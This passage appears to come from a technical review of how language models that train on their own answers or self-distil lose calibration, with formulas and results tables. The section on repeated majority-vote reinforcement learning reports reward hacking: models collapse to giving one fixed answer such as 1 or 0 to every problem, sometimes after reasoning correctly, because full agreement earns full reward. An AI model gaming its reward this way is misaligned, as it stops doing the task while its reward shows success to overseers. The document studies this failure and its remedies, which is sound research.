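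Temperature scaling removed only some of the calibration error. Raising the temperature cannot move a "yes" probability from above 0.5 to below it, so if a model is right 14% of the time but gives "yes" more than 0.5 on nearly every question, its ECE cannot fall much below 0.36. Llama-3-8B after EpiCaR had an ECE of 0.362 with temperature scaling. Qwen-3-1.7B's ECE of 0.079 with temperature scaling may be less impressive than it seems, because the model's accuracy is 42.3% and giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would produce an ECE of 0.077.

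EpiCaR also depends heavily on correct labels for the attempts. If a sound solution lacks the required answer format, the checker marks it wrong and the model learns to assign low confidence to valid reasoning. Yeom and colleagues prevented this by forcing the model to finish each solution in the right format. Without that step, Llama-3-8B's accuracy after training was only 2.56%, and its ECE was 0.580, compared with 0.415 when the step was included.

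Wrong attempts can also be used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a correct solution more probable relative to an incorrect one. Wu and colleagues tested loops that used DPO alone or alternated it with training on correct solutions. One of these loops gave the highest accuracy whenever more than half of the round 0 model's samples were right. When fewer were right, training only on correct solutions usually did better. DPO did not stop the loss of variety, although it preserved somewhat more variety in meaning.

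Better ranking can make sampling more efficient. Yeom and colleagues took a majority vote over sampled solutions, weighting each vote by the model's confidence in that solution. With ten samples from the EpiCaR version of Qwen-3-8B, the weighted vote solved 58.0% of 500 MATH problems, the same as 30 samples from the STaR version. They describe this as a threefold reduction in computation. But the base model also reached 58.0% with an ordinary vote over 30 samples, and with 500 problems the standard error of each score is about two percentage points, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

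## Language models trained on their own majority answers

STaR needs a list of correct answers, but a self-training loop can work without one by sampling several solutions to each question and treating the most frequent final answer as correct. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this majority vote to improve a model's answers without training it, and suggested using the agreement among samples to estimate uncertainty. Training on the majority answer rewards agreement among the samples, so agreement can rise even if the answers get no better.

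### How a vote changes confidence

Suppose a group of similar questions has two possible answers, and the model always gives one of them, the favoured answer, a probability of $p$. For each question it samples three answers, and the majority becomes the label. All three samples show the favoured answer with probability $p^3$, and exactly two of them do so with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The favoured answer therefore wins the vote with probability

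$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

$p'$ is the next model's probability for the favoured answer if it fits these labels but can't tell the questions apart. The table starts at 0.60. The last two columns give the signed gap if the favoured answer is right on 60% or 80% of the questions.

| Round | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Gap if right on 60% | Gap if right on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0 | −0.200 |
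| 1 | 0.648 | 0.649 | +0.048 | −0.152 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.597 | +0.116 | −0.084 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.496 | +0.203 | +0.003 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.327 | +0.299 | +0.099 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.129 | +0.372 | +0.172 |

Confidence rises in the same way whether the favoured answer is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The accuracy of the favoured answer stays at 60% or 80%. In the 60% case, the model starts calibrated and becomes more overconfident every round. In the 80% case, it starts underconfident, is almost perfectly calibrated in round 3, and then becomes overconfident.

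A single sampled answer becomes more accurate because the model gives its favoured answer more often. In the 80% case, the accuracy of one sample rises from 0.56 to 0.78 in five rounds, but it cannot exceed 0.80.

Larger votes speed up the process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for $N$ independent samples, which for odd $N$ is

$$p' = \sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

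With 31 samples, one round raises a confidence of 0.60 to about 0.87, and the next takes it almost to 1.

If the next model instead learned from the vote shares, such as two thirds for one answer and one third for the other, its expected confidence would stay at 0.60, but a single sample from it would be no more accurate than one from the current model. Turning the vote into one hard label causes both the gain in accuracy and the rise in confidence.

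### One round with a large model

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tested one round of self-training on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model. The model sampled 32 solutions to each training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on every solution that reached the majority answer. They did not use the questions' correct answers for this training, though the prompts contained a few worked examples written by people.

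The table shows percentage accuracy on new questions. DROP tests reading and arithmetic, OpenBookQA tests science and common sense, and the ANLI sets test whether a model can tell if one text follows from another.

| Dataset | One solution, before | Majority vote, before | One solution, after | Majority vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
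| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

After training, a single solution was nearly as accurate as the earlier majority vote on the first three datasets and more accurate on the other three. The two-answer example predicts that single answers will approach the vote's accuracy. It can't explain why the vote itself improved, so practice on some questions must have helped the model with others.

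The method depends on agreement predicting correctness at the start. Huang, Gu and colleagues plotted agreement against correctness on the GSM8K training questions and described agreement as well calibrated. Wrong majority answers usually had fewer supporting solutions, so keeping every solution that matches the majority gives wrong answers less weight. A question with 30 matching solutions out of 32 adds 30 training examples, while one with 12 adds only 12.

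They did not repeat this comparison after training, so they did not measure whether agreement remained calibrated. They found that the best sampling temperature for the vote had risen from 0.7 to 1.2, and suggested that training had lowered the entropy of the model's outputs. That inference is reasonable, but lower entropy alone doesn't show whether calibration improved or worsened.

### What sharpening can gain

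Training on its own answers can't give a model new information about the world, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can improve the model by making its existing knowledge easier to use. Calculating the probability a model assigns to a given response is easy, but finding its most probable response can be very hard because there are so many possible token sequences.

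Greedy decoding can miss a model's most probable response. For example, a model might start its response with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4. Three continuations are equally likely after A, while only one is possible after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response with probability 0.2, although the response starting with B has probability 0.4. Training the model on its majority answers could make greedy decoding produce the more probable response.

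In their theory, the model's reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is the log-probability that the base model gives it, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. If $y^*(x)$ is the response with the highest reward, the trained model $\hat\pi$ is sharpened when

$$P_x\bigl[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\bigr] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The trained model must therefore give the base model's favourite response a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. One method they analyse samples $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes on it. Another uses reinforcement learning, which updates the model to raise its average reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of the second method is

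$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With two possible responses, this raises a probability from 0.60 to 0.69 when $\beta = 1$ and to 0.99 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the procedure were repeated with each new model as the next base, three rounds at $\beta = 1$ would raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. If the original base model were kept for both the reward and the penalty, the probability would stay at 0.69 after the first round.

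The gain depends on several assumptions about the base model, most importantly that its most probable response is usually a good one. To test this, Huang, Block and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on responses chosen this way also improved performance in the cases they tried.

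The base model must also produce its best response often enough for sampling to find it. They measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the best response always has a probability of 0.4, the coefficient is 2.5 and six samples have a 95% chance of including it. At a probability of 0.01, the coefficient is 100 and the same chance requires about 300 samples. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that methods that only sample from the base model and calculate probabilities need, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to the coefficient. Fine-tuning on the best of $N$ samples comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage, but it needs other assumptions about the set of possible models.

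The most probable response does not always contain the majority answer. If all three responses beginning with A reach the same final answer, that answer has a total probability of 0.6 and will usually win a vote, even though the response beginning with B is more probable than any one of them.

The theory concerns finding these responses and does not address calibration. If $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are close to zero, the model puts almost all its probability on its most likely response to nearly every prompt. If those responses are right 75% of the time, its signed gap will be about +0.25, so successful sharpening can itself cause overconfidence.

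### Hundreds of short rounds

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeated the majority vote at every step of reinforcement learning, so each step was a very short round of self-training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The updated model then supplied the votes for the next step.

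They ran the loop separately on three sets of problems and tested the model on competition mathematics it had not trained on. At its best, the loop roughly doubled the base model's accuracy with each training set. With 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 older problems from the AIME competition, it did about as well as reinforcement learning with the correct answers.

On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Accuracy kept improving under reinforcement learning with the correct answers. A full pass takes almost 1,100 steps, so the peak came before the model had seen every problem once. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by incoherent text. Accuracy declined similarly on MATH when training continued for more than two passes. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model, also collapsed on DAPO, but its results on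 MATH remained stable.

The reward jumped at about the time accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing the intended task better. If a model always answers 1, all its samples agree and they all earn the full reward, even when the answer is wrong.

A model could also reach full agreement by giving a different fixed answer to each problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why it may settle on one answer for every problem instead. A weight that makes a particular answer more likely on every problem receives training signals from all of them, while a weight that affects only one problem receives signals from that problem alone. Once a general preference for the answer 1 makes 1 the majority answer on more problems, training on those problems strengthens the preference. However, the theory predicted the outcomes of individual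 runs no more accurately than always predicting collapse would have.

A collapsed model may still be able to work out the right answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions. In its reasoning, the model reached the correct results, 68.4 grams of sucrose in one case and the maximum speed of a wheel in the other, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both questions. Both responses earned the full reward because every sample had the same final answer, 0.

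### When wrong labels do harm

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) measured the accuracy of the majority labels during reinforcement learning and found that it kept falling before the model's performance dropped sharply. When the researchers excluded wrong labels from training, performance remained stable, which is strong evidence that those labels caused the collapse. The confirmation bias that Arazo and colleagues described in classifiers follows a similar pattern.

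However, Shafayat and colleagues' early results show that wrong labels don't always do much harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that if the wrong labels in a whole batch of questions push the model's weights in unrelated directions, their effects may largely cancel out, and training with them can resemble training on correct answers. A shared error, such as favoring the answer 1 on every problem, doesn't cancel out.

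*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that models trained on their own majority answers changed faster and collapsed sooner with 16 or more samples per question. Rewards for low-entropy outputs, which require no vote, produced the same pattern. Self-certainty, a reward for confidence that measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, avoided collapse at every sample size but brought little improvement.

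### When the model also writes the questions

Most loops of this kind use questions written by people. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains two copies of the same base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's samples agree on an answer. The loop then keeps the questions with intermediate agreement and trains the Solver to match its own majority answer to each.

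If agreement were perfectly calibrated, the majority answer would be wrong on half of the questions that earn the Challenger the highest reward. The loop is designed to select questions that are difficult but still useful for learning, which means selecting questions whose labels are uncertain.

According to *R-Zero*'s project page, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.58 to 48.06 in the first round, then to 48.44 and 49.07 in the next two. Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 49.18 to 54.69 over three rounds, also with its largest gain in the first.

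In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued the loop for ten rounds on the smaller model. The score rose from 46.17 for the base model to a peak of 49.10 in round 3, then fell to 34.60 by round 10.

With GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge, an estimated 76.5% of the generated questions were valid in round 1, but only 39.5% were valid in round 5. The others had contradictory assumptions, missing conditions or similar faults. The agreement filter lowered the valid share further, to 27.64% of the round 5 training data. A faulty question often has no single answer, so the model's sampled answers to it may disagree by about the amount the filter selects for.

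Li and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that these faulty questions were part of the problem. They trained one model on 1,273 generated questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid questions repaired. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.91, compared with 46.54 for the other. The questions also became repetitive, with the five most common types growing from 17% of the training data in round 1 to 69% in round 5.

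By round 10, the Solver's majority answer was correct on only 2.06% of the valid questions. The Solver still scored 34.60 on the standard tests, so the low figure doesn't mean it had lost nearly all its mathematical ability. The Challenger had moved to questions on which the Solver's votes were almost useless as labels.

*MM-Zero* (2026) uses a related loop, also without outside data, to train models that answer questions about images. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still increasing in the fifth. The two loops differ in several ways, so self-training of this kind probably doesn't start to do harm at a fixed round.

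### What these experiments tell us about calibration

Huang, Gu et al. compared agreement with accuracy before training, but three other papers (Shafayat et al.; Huang, Yu et al.; Li et al.) do not report how calibration changed over the rounds, so conclusions about overconfidence in these loops depend mostly on inference.

After Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed, almost all of its samples agreed, but most of its answers were wrong. Its confidence, measured by agreement, was therefore close to 1 and far above its accuracy. This doesn't tell us what confidence the model would state if asked, or when its confidence first exceeded its accuracy. Calibration could have started to worsen well before accuracy peaked.

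Token entropy can rise even as a model becomes more confident in its final answers. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random tokens before its fixed answer, so its token entropy was very high although its final answers had almost no entropy. An experimenter who expected overconfidence to lower token entropy would have missed the problem. Measuring agreement between final answers would have shown the rise in confidence.

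Sumit and colleagues trained a model on its most confident answers and found a small rise in overconfidence, but they used individual answers rather than majority votes.

Wrong labels are not the only possible cause of overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports severe overconfidence after reinforcement learning with correct answers too. The two-answer example shows how this can happen. If the favoured answer is right on a fraction $a$ of questions that the model can't tell apart, and the model gives it with probability $p$, the average reward is

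$$a p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

If a model's favoured answer to a two-choice question is correct with probability $a = 0.60$, rewarding correct answers through reinforcement learning encourages overconfidence. The expected reward rises from 0.52 when the model gives the favoured answer with probability $p = 0.60$ to a maximum of 0.60 at $p = 1$, where the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.40. Training with cross-entropy on the same correct answers would settle at $p = 0.60$. To measure how much overconfidence comes from the majority labels, researchers would need to compare self-training on those labels with the same reinforcement learning on correct answers.

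### Ways to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same training step on several different tests. Stopping at the step with the highest accuracy on a small labelled set (1% of DAPO) therefore preserved most of the gain on the other tests. But that step may not have the best calibration, so choosing a step for both accuracy and calibration requires measuring both on the labelled set.

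Another remedy is to calculate the majority answers once with the base model and keep them fixed. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this made training much more stable and gave accuracy comparable to that of changing labels. Fixed labels keep out the mistakes the model learns during training, but they still contain the base model's mistakes. In the two-answer example, the favoured answer would be the fixed label on 64.8% of questions, and training with cross-entropy would hold confidence at 0.648 in every later round. A reward for matching those labels would still push confidence towards 1, so fixed labels may prevent a collapse but leave the model overconfident.

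Training on easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO, judging ease either by how often the base model was correct or, without labels, by how often its samples agreed. Neither subset led to a collapse during three passes through the data, and accuracy reached about the same level as training on the full set with correct answers. The average reward soon settled near 0.9, leaving little to gain from further agreement, though a longer run could still have collapsed.

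Self-training was also more stable on very small problem sets. When Shafayat and colleagues trained directly on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, without their answers, the model settled on one answer for nearly every problem and accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that training stops changing the model once its samples agree on all the problems, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree. *TTRL* (2025) also trains on test problems without their answers, an approach known as test-time reinforcement learning, to adapt a model to the questions it has to answer.

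Other methods are designed to make the votes more reliable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes labels from rephrased versions of the same question, so an error caused by one wording is less likely to be reinforced. In tests on three Qwen models, vote accuracy remained stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how strongly the samples agree on each problem and how often the majority answer changes, and intervenes when these signs suggest a correct answer may be disappearing. Neither method can detect an error that appears consistently in every version of a question.

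External evidence can help when the majority answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before they influence the vote, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't automatically gain support. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's Challenger a few human-written examples and adds human-written questions to the Solver's training.

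Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, teaches the Solver to reject invalid questions and penalises the Challenger for repeating the same type of task. Its mathematics score reached 51.92 in round 10, while R-Zero's had fallen to 34.60. R-Quest depends on outside information, because GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the labels used to teach the Solver which questions were invalid, and some of those examples remained in every later round. Even so, only 54.69% of its majority answers to valid questions were correct in round 10, although the model was still improving on the standard tests.

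## On-policy self-distillation from a better-informed copy

A self-training loop can also use a correct solution without training the model to reproduce it. In on-policy self-distillation, a language model (the student) answers a question, and a copy of it (the teacher) receives the same question plus extra material, such as a correct solution, a demonstration or feedback. At every token of the student's answer, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and the student trains to match them. The method is called "on-policy" because the student trains on answers it has just sampled itself.

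### How one step works

If $x$ is the question, $z$ the extra material and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$, a common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x, z, y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

The gradient calculation treats the teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ as constants. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) interprets this loss as a separate reward for each token, equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. A token's reward is +0.41 if the student gives it a probability of 0.6 and the teacher 0.9, and −1.39 if the student gives it 0.4 and the teacher 0.1.

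In STaR, the model trains on a stored set of correct answers. In on-policy self-distillation, the student samples new answers at every step, learns from wrong answers too, and trains on probabilities rather than single target tokens. There is no fixed boundary between rounds. Some versions keep the teacher at the starting weights or update it slowly toward the student. Others always give the teacher the student's latest weights, which makes every step a short round. In that case, the training signal comes from the difference between the two prompts, because with identical prompts the teacher would return the student's own probabilities.

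Two widely used methods differ mainly in the extra material they give the teacher. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) provides an expert demonstration, while Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) provides feedback or one of the model's own successful attempts.

### Confidence without the grounds for it

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that this loop teaches overconfidence. They prompt the model to end each answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The loss includes the score's tokens, so the student learns to reproduce both the teacher's reasoning and its stated confidence.

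Suppose the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, reports a confidence of 0.95, while the student, without the solution, is right 60% of the time. The teacher's confidence may be perfectly calibrated for a model that has the solution, but if the student copies it, the student has a signed gap of +0.35.

The formal argument compares the student's chance of success, $\mu(x)$, with the teacher's, $\mu_T(x,z)$. The student can't calculate $\mu_T$ from the question alone if the extra material is informative. Under squared error, its best estimate is $\mu(x)$, which is also the calibrated answer. But training deliberately supplies material that helps, so the teacher's average chance of success is higher than the student's:

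$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(x,z) - \mu(x)\bigr] > 0$$

Selecting helpful material matters more than the difference in information between teacher and student. Suppose the extra material were honest feedback that sometimes raised the teacher's confidence to 0.9 and sometimes lowered it to 0.1, with an average of 0.6. A student that learned this average would be calibrated. The loss above would bring the student close to it, at 0.63, because the loss averages the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

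The proof also leaves out the fact that the teacher assigns its confidence after reading the student's answer. The teacher could therefore compare that answer with the solution and give a low number when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues' prompts make it hard to tell whether it does. Their example of an SDFT demonstration ends with a stated confidence of 1.0, so the teacher may just copy that number from its prompt. Testing the same demonstrations without that line would separate copying from the effect of knowing the solution.

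### What happened to stated confidence

The main experiments used two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and a task that requires choosing the right software tool and its inputs. Each table cell gives the values for the base model, after SDFT, and after SDPO, in that order.

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE |
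|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 31.0 / 49.1 / 80.6 | 0.897 / 0.972 / 0.935 | +0.587 / +0.481 / +0.129 | 0.587 / 0.486 / 0.157 |
| Qwen, tools | 64.7 / 67.6 / 66.2 | 0.971 / 0.996 / 0.973 | +0.324 / +0.320 / +0.311 | 0.324 / 0.321 / 0.298 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 33.8 / 45.2 / 63.0 | 0.831 / 0.882 / 0.949 | +0.493 / +0.430 / +0.319 | 0.492 / 0.429 / 0.286 |
| Olmo, tools | 54.4 / 67.6 / 68.0 | 0.911 / 0.981 / 0.985 | +0.367 / +0.305 / +0.305 | 0.367 / 0.304 / 0.314 |

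Mean confidence rose after self-distillation in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons with the base model, as they predict. Accuracy rose by more, so the signed gap and ECE fell in all eight. These results contradict their claim that self-distillation widens the overconfidence gap.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting how the model assigns confidence. If Qwen's chemistry accuracy had stayed at its original 31%, the confidence it stated after SDPO would have left a gap of +0.625, larger than the gap before training.

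This overconfidence also arises without a better-informed teacher. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers and has no such teacher. ECE was higher after GRPO than after SDPO in three of the four combinations of model and task. The researchers also tested twelve leading models on the chemistry questions and describe a "scaling law" of miscalibration, but Claude Opus 4.6's mean confidence (0.838) matched its accuracy (83.8%). The developers' training methods are largely undisclosed, so these results don't show that self-distillation caused the other models' overconfidence.

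Some of the rankings show clearer damage. When Qwen trained with SDFT on the tool task, a stricter version of AUROC that gives no credit for ties fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because nearly every answer had a confidence close to 1. Ordinary AUROC could have been at most 0.54 after training. However, the strict measure improved in six of the eight comparisons.

Calibration did get worse when models trained on one task were tested on the other, with ECE above the base model's in all four cases. The largest increase was for Olmo on chemistry, from 0.492 to 0.574, and the other three were 0.014 or less. The reported accuracies on the tool task are all consistent with a test of only 68 questions, so differences that small mean little.

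Zhang and colleagues plot accuracy and calibration loss during training but don't list the values. They do report results for two successive stages of SDFT. The next table shows the models' results on the tool task as they train first on chemistry and then on tools.

| Stage | Qwen confidence | Qwen ECE | Qwen strict ranking | Olmo ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.971 | 0.324 | 0.396 | 0.367 |
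| After chemistry | 0.991 | 0.329 | 0.166 | 0.381 |
| After chemistry, then tools | 0.999 | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.294 |

Qwen's confidence had become useless for ranking answers by the second stage, while Olmo's ECE rose slightly and then fell below its starting value. The two models show no sign of a common turning point, though the stages trained on different tasks and so aren't repeated rounds of the same loop.

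### Replacing the teacher's number

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CaOPD, keeps the teacher's guidance on reasoning but replaces the confidence target. For each training question, the student makes eight attempts without the extra material, and a checker finds the fraction that are correct. If five are correct, the target is 0.625. CaOPD writes this number at the end of the student's answer and in the teacher's prompt, then calculates the usual loss. This trains the student to state a confidence based on what it can do alone, and new attempts update the target as the student improves.

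ECE was lower than with ordinary self-distillation in all eight comparisons. The smallest drop was from 0.157 to 0.141, for Qwen on chemistry with SDPO, and the largest was from 0.429 to 0.176, for Olmo on chemistry with SDFT. Accuracy never dropped by more than 0.4 percentage points and sometimes rose. The signed gaps between confidence and accuracy still ranged from −0.118 to +0.227, so one version became noticeably underconfident while another's confidence stayed well above its accuracy.

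CaOPD's target is the model's success rate on a question, so every attempt at that question gets the same target. If five of eight attempts succeed, correct and wrong attempts would both get 0.625. This can teach a model which questions are difficult for it, but doesn't directly train it to spot its own mistakes. Yeom and colleagues' training on wrong attempts, in contrast, labels each solution separately.

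*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also supports using a target that the student can work out. A small predictor estimates accuracy from the model's internal activations, and the model then learns to state that estimate. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 for a Qwen model and from 0.634 to 0.140 for a Ministral model, and AUROC rose for both.

### Whether a certain teacher makes the student certain

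The remaining part of Zhang and colleagues' theory concerns entropy. If $A$ is the reasoning, knowing $Z$ as well as the question $X$ reduces the average uncertainty about it by their conditional mutual information:

$$H(A\mid X,Z) = H(A\mid X) - I(A;Z\mid X)$$

They conclude that the teacher is more certain and that the student must sharpen to match it. The equation supports the first claim under its assumptions, but whether the second holds depends on the loss.

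The loss above is reverse KL, which penalises the student for giving probability to tokens the teacher considers unlikely. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and penalises the student for neglecting tokens the teacher considers likely. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that a student trained to convergence with forward KL has, on average,

$$H(\text{student}) = H(\text{teacher}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

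In the earlier example with honest feedback, the teacher's entropy is 0.325 nats whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.1. A student trained with forward KL, without access to the teacher's feedback, settles at 0.60, which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The difference, 0.348 nats, is the remaining divergence. So the student is less certain than its teacher, but may still be more certain than it was before training.

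Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, but can raise it when the student can't come close to matching the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B on chemistry with SDPO's default loss, which lies midway between forward and reverse KL, and entropy stayed stable. Entropy collapsed when they used pure reverse KL, or a teacher that always had the student's latest weights. Each result comes from a single run.

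These results limit how far *The Illusion of Certainty* applies to the methods in use. Zhang and colleagues ran SDPO with reverse KL instead of its default loss. Zucchet and Linderman point out that the SDFT paper describes reverse KL while its code uses forward KL, so a run with that code would not use the loss that the entropy argument is based on. *VASPO* (2026) also puts the teacher first in the KL divergence in its general definition of the standard loss.

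Other experiments disagree about the direction of entropy and its cause:

- *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that student entropy rose when the teacher wrote in a "thinking" mode with extended reasoning and fell sharply when it did not. Replacing the reference solution barely changed the fall, which suggests that the information in the solution wasn't its cause.
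- In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), entropy went from 0.24 to 0.22 over about 100 steps for Qwen3-4B, but from 0.41 to 1.29 for a model whose training was collapsing.
- *H²SD* (2026) reports a strong fall in entropy with reverse KL alone on logic problems, along with lower or stagnant accuracy.

Reasoning can also become less varied without losing accuracy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that a teacher given one of the model's own correct solutions favours answers that resemble it. Common solutions are used as demonstrations more often, so training makes them even more common. The self-distilled models matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning on average accuracy, but gained less from additional attempts at a problem.

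### Expressed doubt and accuracy

A model can also show uncertainty in its reasoning with words such as "wait" or "maybe". In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten such words appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to 100 mathematics problems.

| Extra material in the prompt | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Doubt words |
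|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its detailed reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers explain much of the decline, but doubt also became less frequent, falling from 14 to about 5 words per thousand tokens.

A student working without the solution may need doubt to catch mistakes, even though the teacher, which has the solution, has little need for it. In SDPO training with the full solution, the student's accuracy on AIME24, a mathematics competition outside the training data, dropped by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO's drop was smaller when the teacher's prompt left out the detailed reasoning.

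Training on stored answers had a similar effect. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the solution in its prompt, and its AIME24 accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they used 800 correct answers that it had written unaided, accuracy fell only to 51.0%. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports lower accuracy in all five models fine-tuned on their own reasoning with the doubt suppressed.

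To test whether losing these words causes harm, Kim and colleagues penalised them during GRPO. Accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. The penalty also shortened the answers, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of reasoning less.

On science questions, the same training can reduce doubt and improve accuracy. *I-SDPO* (2026) reports that SDPO averaged 65.7% accuracy across four sciences, compared with 56.7% for GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between science and mathematics to the range of problems. Their chemistry dataset has only six main question types, while the mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems and the tests contain unfamiliar ones. When they trained on at most 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly scored well on those problems with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind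 GRPO. Training on fewer problems also hurt performance on new ones more, so high training scores alone could be misleading.

These counts don't measure calibration. But if a model sounds surer while its accuracy falls, as it did in mathematics, its confidence has probably become less reliable. Rising accuracy on science questions can offset rising confidence, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' chemistry results.

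### A teacher that changes with the student

Updating the teacher lets the increase in confidence accumulate. Suppose the extra material doubles the odds that the model gives its preferred answer, and that this answer is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the student matches the teacher completely before each update. If confidence starts at 0.60, it rises to 0.75, 0.86 and 0.92 over three updates. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) goes from −0.20 to −0.05, +0.06 and +0.12, so the second update turns underconfidence into overconfidence. With a frozen teacher, confidence would stop at 0.75.

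Results differ on how slowly the teacher must be updated. In Zucchet and Linderman's chemistry runs, a teacher whose weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at each step behaved much like a frozen one. Kim and colleagues used the same rate in mathematics and found that answers shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further than with a frozen teacher. Zucchet and Linderman tracked entropy, while Kim and colleagues tracked length and accuracy, so the same problem might not have shown up in the chemistry runs' stable entropy curve.

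The harm can also appear later in training. *Learning from the Self-future* (2026) applied on-policy self-distillation to a diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens in parallel instead of generating them from left to right. Performance improved at first, but in some settings it later collapsed.

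## Repeated self-revision without retraining

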